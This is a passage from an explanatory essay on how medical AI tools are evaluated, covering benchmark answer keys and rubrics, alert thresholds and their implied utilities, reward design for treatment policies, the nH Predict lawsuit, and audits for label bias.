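Developers also use such answers for training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones. They then tested both copies on questions neither had seen and scored them against the new answers. The copy trained on the new answers scored 71.4%, compared with 62.6% for the other.

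The experiment shows how much the choice of answer key matters, but it does not prove that the corrections made the model nine points better at medicine, because the test answers came from the same process as the winning copy's training answers. Grading both copies against physicians' answers would be a better test. A difference of this size could erase or double the gaps between the top three published results on the benchmark. Anthropic used MedCalc-Bench when it launched Claude for Healthcare, and Ye and colleagues present evidence that the company probably used the original version. The benchmark's creators have since released updates.

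### What a rubric rewards

A medical calculation usually has one right answer once people agree on the rule, but advice about a patient who is losing weight does not. Evaluators therefore often grade such advice with a rubric, a checklist that awards points for what a good answer should include. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. Whoever writes the criteria decides what good care includes and how much each part matters.

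The rubrics for the five cases on which o1-preview scored 89% drew on the consensus of 25 experts. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique of the Science study by allenlimd, argues that these rubrics favoured long answers. One question, about investigating unexplained weight loss, offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted nothing for unnecessary tests. An abdominal scan earned one point, as did asking whether the patient could afford food.

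Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of ten useful tests. A physician orders the five most important, and a model orders all ten along with ten that the patient doesn't need. The model wins 10 to 5. If the rubric took off half a point for each unnecessary test, they would tie at 5, and if it took off a full point, the physician would win 5 to 0. The answers are the same in all three cases, so the result depends on how bad the people who wrote the rubric think unnecessary testing is.

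The emergency department experiment is less open to this criticism because it limited everyone to five diagnoses. The model's lead was much smaller in that experiment than on the cases scored with the weight-loss rubric. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, including the use of physicians' scores from an earlier study, so it is hard to tell how much of the larger lead came from scoring.

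Physicians also have to interpret a rubric when they grade. In the Science study, two physicians graded each set of answers. The table includes kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the physicians graded | Same grade | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning on teaching cases | 99% | 0.89 |
| List of diagnoses on published cases | 84% | 0.66 |
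| Choice of next test on published cases | 87% | 0.26 |
| List of diagnoses for emergency patients | 54% | 0.51 |

Kappa is low for the choice of next test because nearly every answer received the top grade, so the physicians would often have agreed by chance. They gave the same grade least often for the emergency patients, the only cases in the table taken from real hospital records. These figures measure how consistently two people applied a rubric, and other physicians might have written a different rubric.

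Patients might also want different criteria. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as a patient might ask them. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that the physicians judged more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The groups were very small, but Bean's participants struggled to use correct suggestions, so a rubric that rewards only medical completeness could favour answers that patients find less useful.

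### What the benchmarks leave out

Even a perfect answer key covers only the questions that someone chose to include. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) examined 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks. All four work for Apple. They used GPT-5.2 to classify the questions, and two physicians who reviewed a sample of 80 found 97% of the labels reasonable.

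| Type of question | Share of benchmark questions | Share of visits to US doctors' offices |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Only 6.4% of the questions were about children, and only 4.6% were about people over 65. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2%. Text copied directly from medical records, such as a discharge summary, appeared in 0.6%, so a model could fail every one of those questions and lose only 0.6 percentage points on a score that combined all the questions. The benchmarks included 73 questions involving suicidal thoughts and 36 involving self-harm, but only 14 of these came from the newest group of benchmarks, which includes simulated conversations with a chatbot.

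About one in six questions came from 857 invented cases about sleep and fitness data. The researchers counted each case as several questions, following the benchmark's divisions. This counting makes the collection look more varied than it is.

Office visits are an imperfect comparison, because people ask chatbots about things they would never take to a doctor. The age figures are also uncertain, since many people do not give their age and the classification may have counted them as ordinary adults. Rajkomar and colleagues argue only that a high overall score provides almost no evidence about whether models do worse on the missing topics. That seems right for suicidal patients in particular, for whom a rare failure could be fatal.

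### Why researchers still use prepared cases

Raman and colleagues argue that health care needs benchmarks, although they accept that benchmarks cannot predict how a model will perform with patients. With prepared cases, researchers can give every model the same facts and compare the answers with the same key. Real patients differ from one another, and nobody can treat the same patient afresh with each model's advice to see which works best. Brodeur and colleagues could show that o1-preview improved on GPT-4 (88.6% versus 72.9%) because both had answered the same 70 cases.

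Prepared cases are also useful for studying curation. Lopez and colleagues could measure the effect of a misleading opinion only because the rest of the case stayed the same. Vignettes also let researchers study rare or dangerous situations without waiting for them to occur or putting anyone at risk.

The argument is weaker if a hospital or company uses the ranking to choose a product. In Bean's study, Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming conditions when given the full scenario and the best when talking to participants. Its lead with participants was small enough to be chance, but the results give little reason to trust the full-scenario ranking. Raman and colleagues say that better benchmarks could reproduce patients' wording and the back-and-forth of a conversation. They estimate that this would account for about half of the gap in Bean's study, and that finding the rest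 would require watching what people do with the advice.

In a study by Abaluck and colleagues, health workers thought a language model improved their notes, but the model did not help them direct tests for conditions such as malaria to the patients who needed them. A vignette can rule out a model that fails even when a clinician has prepared the case. If a model passes, developers still need to test it with the people who will use it.

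## Setting thresholds and rewards: what each error is taken to cost

Hospitals have to decide how bad each kind of error is when they choose the score that triggers an alert, and developers have to do the same when they choose what to reward in a treatment policy. Hospitals can't tell from any accuracy figure whether catching more sick patients is worth interrupting staff more often.

### Probability and utility

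Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, separate probability and utility, which medical advice usually mixes. Probability is the chance that an outcome will happen, and utility is a number for how good or bad that outcome would be for a particular person. One way to measure utility is the standard gamble, in which a person chooses between living with an illness for certain and a treatment that brings either full health or death. The researcher varies the odds until the person has no preference. If that happens at a 10% risk of death, life with the illness has a utility of 0.9 for that person, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health.

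People who agree on every probability can still disagree about what to do. Yu and colleagues give the example of a 14-year-old boy whose height has always been at the 10th percentile. In a test, his growth hormone peaks at 8, which is low by the American cut-off of 10 but normal in many countries, where the cut-off is 7. His height has no known genetic cause, and his bone development is not delayed. Treatment would mean two years of daily injections, with rare side effects and perhaps no extra height. The boy might think even a chance of 2 more centimetres is worth it, while his doctor or his insurer might not.

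The researchers gave this case to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, and told it to answer as the doctor, the insurance company or the parents. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), it recommended treatment when answering as an endocrinologist and gave a scientific rationale for refusing treatment when answering as an insurance representative. Newer models may answer differently. A person told to argue for an insurer would probably do the same, and Yu and colleagues think it is useful that people can steer a model. The danger is that a patient or doctor may see the answer without knowing what instructions the model was given.

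A model with no assigned role still has a default answer, which depends partly on the people who helped train it. Developers have people rank a model's answers, and a program learns from the rankings which answers to reward. OpenAI has not published the details for GPT-4, but Yu and colleagues note that the company used only about 40 contractors for an earlier model, InstructGPT.

Isaac Kohane, a coauthor of the article, later tested GPT-4, Gemini and Claude on 200 pairs of simulated patients. Kohane alone decided which patient in each pair should come first. Harvard Magazine reports that the models agreed with him on easy cases but much less when both patients needed urgent care. GPT-4 sometimes gave contradictory answers, which is a fault whatever one's values. Disagreement with Kohane is less clearly an error, because another doctor might have ranked the patients differently.

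### What a threshold implies

An alert threshold implies a judgment about utility even if nobody has stated one. Let p be the chance that a patient has the condition, B the harm avoided by flagging a patient who has it, and C the harm done by flagging a patient who doesn't.

expected gain from flagging = p × B − (1 − p) × C

Flagging is worthwhile when this is above zero. The two sides balance when:

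B ÷ C = (1 − p) ÷ p

A hospital that flags patients once their risk reaches 10% is treating one missed case as 9 times as bad as one false alarm, since 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. At 20% the ratio is 4, and at 50% the two errors count equally. The threshold implies a ratio even if the hospital chose it only to keep the workload manageable.

Researchers can use the same ratio to judge whether an alert does more good than harm. Yu and colleagues mention decision curve analysis, a method published in 2006 that avoids asking people directly for their utilities. It calculates:

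net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false alerts and n the number of patients. The formula converts the false alerts into an equivalent number of missed cases and subtracts that number from the true alerts. A hospital with no alert has a net benefit of zero.

### The sepsis alert at Michigan

For example, Wong and colleagues reported results for version 2 of Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan, where 4.1% of the encounters they analysed involved sepsis. At the threshold they used, the model flagged 60% of the encounters with sepsis and 17% of those without it. Per 1,000 encounters, that is about 25 true alerts (41 × 0.60 = 24.6) and 163 false ones (959 × 0.17).

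| One missed case is as bad as | p | True alerts | Deduction for false alerts | Net benefit per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 false alarms | 0.10 | 24.6 | 163 ÷ 9 = 18.1 | +6.5 |
| 4 false alarms | 0.20 | 24.6 | 163 ÷ 4 = 40.8 | −16.2 |

The same alerts are worth having in the first row but worse than no alerts in the second. The result changes sign at a ratio of about 6.6, the number of false alerts for each true one. If a missed case is more than about 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital would do better to check every patient, because missing 16 cases would be worse than making the 796 unnecessary checks that the model avoids.

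The negative result applies to this threshold, not to the model as a whole. A hospital that considers a missed case only four times as bad as a false alarm should raise the threshold, which would remove many false alerts along with some true ones.

The formula also counts every true alert as fully useful, including those about patients whom doctors are already treating. If staff learned nothing new from half of Michigan's true alerts, a missed case would have to be about 13 times as bad as a false alarm for the alerts to be worthwhile.

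Whether a ratio of 6.6 or 13 is reasonable depends mostly on what staff do when the alert sounds. If a nurse spends two minutes looking at the patient, almost anyone would accept 13 false alarms to catch one case of sepsis. If each alert leads to blood cultures and antibiotics, the answer is less obvious, because some patients would suffer side effects from drugs they didn't need. The two errors also affect different people. A missed case harms the patient, while false alarms take up nurses' time and may delay other patients' care.

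Over the four months of the study, the Michigan threshold would have flagged about 51 encounters a day, about 7 of them with sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted individual scores instead of encounters, staff at the four health systems would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. The number fell to between 4 and 8 when an alert counted as correct if it came at any time during the stay before sepsis began.

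Alerts were most frequent just after admission. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number, but the positive predictive value remained low. Net benefit gives every false alarm the same weight, which is probably too simple. A nurse who has answered 40 false alarms may respond more slowly to the next alert, so each additional false alarm is likely to do more harm than the one before.

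### Why a threshold does not transfer

A threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold, it would miss more than the 40% of cases it already misses at 14. If Emory copied Michigan's, it would catch more cases, but its staff would face more false alarms. Either hospital would have changed the trade-off between missed cases and staff time without deciding to.

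Copying the sensitivity instead of the score does not solve this. Wong and colleagues chose a sensitivity of 60% to compare the sites, and described it as simulating a highly sensitive threshold, although it misses two cases in five. At that sensitivity, Michigan had about seven false alerts for each true one, while Emory and Oregon had about three. A hospital that wants to apply a particular ratio needs to know the actual risk at each score among its own patients, because a score of 14 on Epic's scale of 0 to 100 does not necessarily mean a 14% chance of sepsis.

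### Values inside a reward

Developers of a treatment policy have to state their values as numbers when they define its reward. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) compared 14 reward designs for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. The main analysis used the records of 44,894 patients in a South Korean registry.

Most of the designs relied on the modified Rankin Scale, which measures disability from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard reward used the patient's score after three months:

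reward = −(score ÷ 6) − 0.3 if the patient died + 0.1 if the score was 0 or 1

There was also a small reward for early improvement, but the records needed to calculate it were missing for about 80% of patients.

These weights imply a standard gamble. The reward is −0.33 for a score of 2 (slight disability), −0.07 for a score of 1 (symptoms, but able to carry on as before) and −1.3 for death. A policy trained on this reward would accept up to a 22% risk of death for a chance to move a patient from 2 to 1, and few patients would probably agree to that. With the disability scale alone, the limit would be 20%. The full reward makes the policy slightly less cautious here because the bonus for a good recovery more than offsets the extra penalty for death.

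Rhee then estimated how much a policy trained on each reward would outperform the doctors. On this scale, one point of disability is worth 0.167.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 |
| Standard, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 |
| Three months, adjusted for expected outcome | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 |
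| Three months, with both outcome and early worsening adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 |
| One year | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 |
| One year, adjusted for expected outcome | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 |

A developer who tried only the second reward could have reported strong statistical evidence that the policy beat the doctors (p = 0.0002). The adjusted rewards showed no clear gain. Even the largest estimated gain corresponds to less than a tenth of a point of disability.

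Rhee attributes the apparent gains to how ill patients were when they arrived. Patients with severe strokes tend to receive more intensive treatment and also have worse outcomes, so a reward based on the raw outcome largely reflects severity, which can look like an effect of treatment in the evaluation. To correct for severity, Rhee trained a separate model to predict each patient's outcome from information that excluded treatment, and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. For example, two patients who both end up with a disability score of 3 would each get a raw reward of −0.5. If the model had predicted 5 for one and 1 for the other, their adjusted rewards would be +0.33 and −0.33.

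In principle, subtracting the predicted outcome should not affect whether the policy beats the doctors, because the prediction is fixed before treatment and changes both totals by the same amount. The three-month comparison is hard to interpret because the adjusted reward also dropped the death penalty and the recovery bonus. The one-year rewards included neither the penalty nor the bonus, yet the estimated gain still disappeared. This suggests that the method of estimating a policy's value from past records was unreliable when the reward contained so much information about severity. This problem is separate from the time-step errors described earlier.

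The study is therefore better evidence about misleading evaluations than about which values a reward should contain. Rhee, who works for the medical AI company JLK, acknowledges that the adjustment might remove up to 27% of a real treatment effect. The doctors in this registry also followed guidelines closely, so a policy had little room to improve on their decisions.

Disability after three months may have been a poor choice of outcome, because these drugs are mainly meant to prevent another stroke and disability depends on many other things. When Rhee looked directly at repeat strokes, no treatment had a significant advantage.

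### nH Predict and the use of a score

The harm an error causes also depends on how people use the prediction. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing facility. It comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit accuses insurance company of using faulty AI* (2023), a sample report used scores for mobility, activity and cognition to estimate the length of stay. The report stated that the patient's health plan had received it "for consideration in authorizing care and treatment".

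If half of 100 similar patients need more than 20 days of care, an estimate of 20 days would help a nursing home plan its beds. But if an insurer stopped paying on day 20, 50 patients would lose coverage while they still needed care. An insurer that stops paying when a patient's chance of still needing care falls to 50% treats ending coverage too early and paying for too long as equally bad. An insurer that waits until the chance falls to 10% treats ending coverage too early as nine times as bad, even though the estimate is just as accurate.

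The estates of Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff filed the original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to end coverage. The case concerns Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run to provide Medicare coverage. The plaintiffs allege that the company overrode doctors' decisions using a model it knew had a 90% error rate, and that it counted on only about 0.2% of policyholders appealing. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they allege that the company used AI "in place of real medical professionals".

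Healthcare Dive explains that, according to the lawsuit, the 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned. If 0.2% of 10,000 patients appealed and 90% of them won, 18 of 20 denials would be reversed, and the figure would not cover the other 9,980 patients. The error rate among those patients could be much lower, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. It could also be high, since very ill patients may be unable to appeal. A reversal shows only that someone later decided the plan should pay, not that the estimated length of stay was wrong.

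High reversal rates are also common across the industry. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that patients appealed about 12% of the 3.2 million requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2023, and that insurers or reviewers overturned more than 80% of the appealed denials. Potter is a critic of the industry, but this comparison makes the 90% figure less distinctive.

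A more direct allegation comes from an investigation by the news outlet STAT, described in InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. STAT said that internal documents set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, which is about five hours on a 20-day projection. If managers applied this goal to each patient, clinicians would have had almost no room to disagree with the software.

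UnitedHealth, which has called nH Predict "a guide", told Healthcare Dive that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions and that it bases them on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company denies the allegations except for some specific facts. It admits that Lokken's medical records show a fractured leg and ankle, that someone appealed on his behalf, and that his plan did not cover the services he received after the denial, but it does not admit that an algorithm made the decision.

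Judge John Tunheim granted part of UnitedHealth's request to dismiss the case in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can Proceed, Federal Judge Rules* (2025) reports that he dismissed four claims, including negligence and insurance bad faith. DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025) says the claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts and its duty of good faith can continue. A judge ruling on a request to dismiss considers whether claims could succeed if the allegations were true, so the ruling did not determine how the company used nH Predict.

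The remaining claims depend more on what the company promised its members than on the software's accuracy. In their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not know nH Predict would replace the promised review process. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, including any that show whether it designed the technology to override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

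The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that on 1 September the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. As of September 2026, the court had not certified the case as a class action or decided whether the plaintiffs' allegations about nH Predict are true.

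## Tests that expose formulation choices

Developers usually test a model on records they kept out of training. If those records have the same kind of label as the training records, the test measures how well the model reproduces the label. It doesn't measure the gap between the label and the target, which caused many of the failures described so far.

### Why a shared label hides errors

Imagine that researchers could measure the target on the same scale as the label. Let T be a patient's true value on the target, L the label, and B = L − T the label's error. The best possible model predicts the average label among patients with the same inputs x:

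f(x) = E[L | x] = E[T | x] + E[B | x]

An ordinary test compares the model's prediction f(x) with the label L. Among patients with inputs x, the prediction equals the label on average however large B is, so the model passes. Comparing f(x) with T would reveal an average error of E[B | x], but nobody recorded T.

More records do not remove the label's error, because they bring the model closer to E[L | x], the expected label given the inputs, which includes that error. Testing at another hospital can catch a model that depends on one hospital's practices. But if the second hospital also spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, a model that predicts cost will look accurate there too. If the label's errors differ between the hospitals, accuracy may fall, and researchers could easily blame the model for a fault in the label.

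*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) considers a model that scores applications from men and women and perfectly predicts a label that favours one sex. The bias that the label adds to the model equals how much the label favours that sex on average, multiplied by how well the inputs distinguish men from women. Leaving sex out of the inputs therefore removes the added bias only if the remaining inputs do not reveal the applicant's sex.

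Social scientists have long dealt with this problem when measuring constructs, which are things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures its construct. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes seven kinds of evidence for it. These include whether the values look plausible, whether they cover everything that matters, whether they agree with established measures of the same construct, and what happens when people use them.

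Jacobs and Wallach distinguish predictive validity from accuracy on unseen records. A measure of health need should predict related facts that were not used to build it, such as later illness. The cost score predicted unseen patients' costs well but failed this test. Agreement between two measures is also weak evidence of validity if both have the same flaw. Tools that predict crime from arrest records would probably agree with each other, even though none accounts for crimes that never led to an arrest.

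### Comparing the target, the label and other outcomes

The easiest test is to write down the target and the label separately. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations and regulators, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) recommend first asking which decision the tool informs and what an ideal tool would predict, then finding out what the tool actually predicts, which can take some investigation. In their example, a team leader says that a tool predicts "risk", and only the developer's promotional material shows that it predicts cost. The table gives some of their other examples.

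| Tool | Target | What the tool uses instead | Why the two may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage index | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating of urgency and the resources the patient is likely to use | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
| Missed-appointment prediction | Patients who choose not to come | Any missed appointment | Some patients cannot get there |
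| Disease prediction | New disease | A diagnosis code sent to an insurer | Coding varies between doctors and hospitals |
| Mobility score for planning discharge | Inability to live at home without help | Physical mobility and daily activities | Limited mobility is harder to manage on a low income |

The warning sign is a gap between target and label that is likely to be wider for some patients than for others. The test involves no calculation, so a team can get around it by describing the target in words that match the label. Black and colleagues surveyed research on fairness in machine learning and found problem formulation among the least studied stages. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, suggest collecting concerns from the people who will use a system or live with its results before choosing any measure. In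 their example, staff at a rail company ask whether hiring software would save them time or create extra work, and the evaluators turn this into a question about productivity. The example is only an illustration, so it is unclear whether the process would lead a hospital to choose a better label.

If several labels seem defensible, researchers can score the same predictions under each, provided the records are detailed enough to work out every label. They calculate the figures the hospital would rely on, at the threshold it would use. A difference large enough to change the hospital's decision is a warning sign. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions under three definitions of sepsis, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. The model's net benefit was lower under the CDC definition than under the other two. But similar results under several labels can be falsely reassuring. Sepsis-3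 and the CDC definition both depend on clinicians suspecting an infection, so researchers can't use either to tell whether a model finds patients whom clinicians overlooked.

For a tool that ranks patients, researchers should also train a model on each label and compare who gets selected. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) did this in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, using the synthetic version of the data from the cost study. The top 3% of patients under each label accounted for similar shares of most outcomes, within 5 percentage points, but the share of Black patients among them differed by more than 10 points. They also measured how many selections could change: nearly 5% when they varied the weight given to each label, compared with 1% to 2% when they kept one label and allowed slightly less accurate models.

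Comparing groups at equal scores is how the 2019 study found the fault in the cost score. Researchers need the scores, each patient's group, and an outcome that is closer to the target and that the developers did not use in training. The playbook gives the procedure:

1. Rank patients by score and divide them into narrow bands, such as percentiles.
2. Within each band, calculate the average outcome for each group.
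3. Plot these averages against the score, with 95% confidence intervals.
4. If the graph is unclear, run a statistical test at the threshold the hospital uses.

If one group is sicker than another at the same score, its members have to be sicker to get the same help. The outcome used to compare the groups may also have errors, as a count of diagnoses does. Wide score bands can also mislead. If all patients above the threshold go into one band and one group has higher scores within it, that group may look sicker even if the score treats both groups alike.

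The right comparison also depends on the decision. In emergency triage, a quick look at a patient takes little effort and missing a critical condition can be fatal, so Obermeyer and colleagues focused on missed cases. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and the team turned the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes it could find in the records. The existing triage index caught these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients.

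### Checking against what clinicians knew

Researchers can test an alert by repeating its evaluation with only the scores from before clinicians first suspected the illness. They need the times of relevant orders, such as those for cultures and antibiotics. If a patient had no such order before meeting the definition of sepsis, Wong and colleagues used the time the patient met it as the cutoff. If accuracy falls sharply, as Kamran and colleagues found with Epic's first sepsis model, the model was probably relying on what clinicians had already noticed.

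An order is only indirect evidence that staff suspected sepsis. A nurse may have been worried for an hour before anyone ordered a test, so some leakage can remain. Staff also order lactate tests for patients they do not think have sepsis. This evaluation shows little if time zero is already a culture or antibiotic order, as in Dutta's Sepsis-3 results.

Researchers can also show clinicians real cases hour by hour, without the model's score or the final diagnosis, and ask when they would act and which findings would prompt them. They then compare the answers with time zero and the model's inputs. If clinicians would act hours before time zero, as Weissman and colleagues found for antibiotics in sepsis, the label comes too late for that decision. If they would rely on something missing from the inputs, such as how the patient looks, the model may lack that information.

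The cases should include patients who turned out not to have the disease, whom Weissman's survey left out. Clinicians will disagree, so researchers should report the range of answers as well as the average. Holmes and colleagues think that a language model can help by summarising policies and records, but that researchers usually learn about informal workarounds and time pressure only when someone talks to staff.

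### Restoring patients, hiding scores and running trials

To test the effect of exclusions, researchers need to know how many patients they left out and why. Suppose a study of 1,000 patients with a disease excludes 100 because of missing tests, and the model catches 720 of the other 900, or 80%. The true figure would be 72% if the model would have missed all the excluded patients and 82% if it would have caught them all. A wide range means the exclusions could change the conclusion. If the model gives no score to patients with missing tests, only the lower figure applies, which is why a sensitivity of 60% at Michigan fell to about 42%.

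The same test works for inputs. Researchers run the model on the original photographs, notes or patient messages and compare the results with those from the prepared versions. A large drop in performance on the originals is a warning, especially if one group accounts for most of it. But it is right to exclude some cases, such as dying patients who have declined treatment, and raw records contain mistakes that a hospital would correct before using the records.

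Sometimes the excluded patients have no label. One organisation working with Obermeyer's team wanted to find diabetic patients with high blood sugar. It trained a model on tested patients and applied it to everyone, rather than treating untested patients as healthy, which would have overlooked people who rarely see a doctor. It planned to send home tests to the untested patients with the highest predicted blood sugar. Early results suggested that these were disproportionately patients of colour and people from poorer neighbourhoods.

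In a silent evaluation, a hospital runs the model on live records without showing staff the scores, then compares the scores with what later happens. This might reveal lower accuracy than the developer reported, inputs that arrive too late, or more alerts than staff could answer.

A silent evaluation that keeps the original label cannot show that the label is poor. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 randomly chosen patient records to confirm that their code applied each definition correctly. This check finds programming errors but does not test whether a definition suits the hospital. Reviewers could better judge suitability by reading the records of patients with high scores who never met the definition, since some of these patients may have had untreated sepsis.

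Only a trial can show whether using the model improves patients' health. Researchers randomly assign patients, wards or hospitals to care with or without it and compare outcomes such as deaths. If an accurate model doesn't improve outcomes, it may be predicting the wrong thing, or staff may have no useful way to respond. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the outcome a trial measures can also be a narrow proxy. A trial that measured only how soon patients received antibiotics could appear successful even if the patients did no better. Results can also be misleading if the control group gets access to the tool or the developer updates it during the trial.

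Trials of rare outcomes must be very large. Suppose 14% of sepsis patients die and an alert would reduce this to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level of 0.05, a trial needs about 4,400 sepsis patients in each group. If 3% of hospital encounters involve sepsis, that means nearly 150,000 encounters per group. At the stricter level of 0.005 that the guidelines recommend for new claims, each group needs about 7,500 sepsis patients. Randomising whole wards or hospitals would usually require even more patients.

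Developers also retrain sepsis tools frequently, so the tested version may be out of date by the time a trial ends. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing trial data to save money. A trial of every label would still be unrealistic for most hospitals, so they will have to use the cheaper tests to decide which models to put through a trial.

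### A playbook and a checklist

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* organizes several of these tests into a four-step routine. Many hospitals have no list of the algorithms they use, so a hospital first makes one and puts a senior person in charge of keeping it current. Searching its databases for words like "score" and "risk" can turn up algorithms that managers have forgotten. Next, the hospital compares each tool's target with its label and runs the equal-score comparison on the tools most likely to be biased. If it finds bias, it retrains the model on a better label, collects better data or stops using the tool. Finally, it sets up a permanent team to maintain the list, handle complaints and decide when to repeat the audits.

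Obermeyer and colleagues say that in their work with dozens of organisations, poorly chosen labels caused bias far more often than unrepresentative training data did. They don't give counts, and organisations that sought their help may not be typical. The playbook suggests retraining on the outcome that revealed the bias and then drawing the graph again. If the new graph uses that outcome too, the model is again trained and tested on the same label, so the hospital should keep at least one other outcome out of training for the second test.

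*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to check a model for bias that people can use even if they have no patient data. The user defines how a hospital will use the model, gathers the published evidence, and answers 11 questions about six possible sources of bias. These are the label, the model's design, the patients in the training data, the measurements, a lack of tests in different groups, and how people respond to the output.

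The researchers tried the checklist on four widely used models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They had concerns about the label in all four, because readmission measures use of care, which depends on insurance and access as well as illness. They found no published study comparing any of the models' accuracy across racial or income groups.

| Model | Overall finding | One specific concern |
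|---|---|---|
| LACE | Among the most areas of possible bias | Only four inputs, and mixed evidence for the usual threshold |
| HOSPITAL | Among the most areas of possible bias | Only seven inputs |
| Johns Hopkins ACG | Most areas of uncertainty | Developers trained it on insurance claims, but many hospitals use it with their own records |
| HATRIX | Fewest concerns | Predicts all readmissions, including planned ones |

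The concern about Johns Hopkins ACG shows how the checklist can reveal a problem without any data analysis. Hospital records include every prescription a doctor writes, while insurance claims include only those that patients collect. Black patients collect a smaller share of their prescriptions on average, so moving the model from claims to hospital records could change its accuracy differently for them than for other patients.

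Wang and colleagues assessed the models for an imaginary hospital and relied on published reports. They could not estimate how large any bias was, and they stress that the ratings do not show that one model is better than another. A poorly documented model may receive more "unclear" ratings. The checklist is most useful for deciding what to measure next.

### Two lists for 300 places

A hypothetical audit shows how the tests can be used together. A hospital has 300 places in a program that offers extra nursing to people with complex illnesses. One model ranks patients by predicted cost and another by the predicted number of active chronic conditions. The hospital takes the top 300 from each, and 180 patients appear on both lists. Each list also has 120 patients who are not on the other.

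The choice of label does not affect the 180 patients on both lists. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call such cases "stable". When they selected the top 10% of patients, more than half stayed on the list no matter how the researchers weighted the three labels. An auditor with little time should therefore focus on the 240 patients who appear on only one list.

The hospital needs a third outcome that neither model learned to predict. Before anyone joins the program, a nurse phones each patient without knowing which list the patient is on. The nurse records whether the patient has an unmet need that the program could help with, such as medicines they can't manage alone. If the hospital waited until after enrolment, the program might already have met some patients' needs.

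| Patients | Number | With an unmet need |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 180 | 126 (70%) |
| Only on the cost list | 120 | 42 (35%) |
| Only on the conditions list | 120 | 66 (55%) |

The difference between the two groups of 120 is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 32 points. Over the full lists, the difference is only 8 points (56% against 64%), because the lists share 180 people. Switching from cost to conditions would give 24 more of the existing places to people with an unmet need.

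The hospital should also check who did not answer the phone, since people who are hard to reach may have the greatest needs. The audit covers only the 420 patients on at least one list. Someone who never sees a doctor has low costs and few recorded conditions, so both models will probably miss them. Phoning a random sample of patients on neither list would give some idea of how many such people there are.

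### Choosing the third outcome

One objection is that the hospital has replaced one questionable label with another, since a nurse's view of an unmet need is also a judgment. A different outcome could favour the cost list. Suppose that 48 of the 120 patients on only the cost list had an emergency admission in the following year, compared with 36 of those on only the conditions list. The cost list would look better by that measure, although a difference of this size could be chance.

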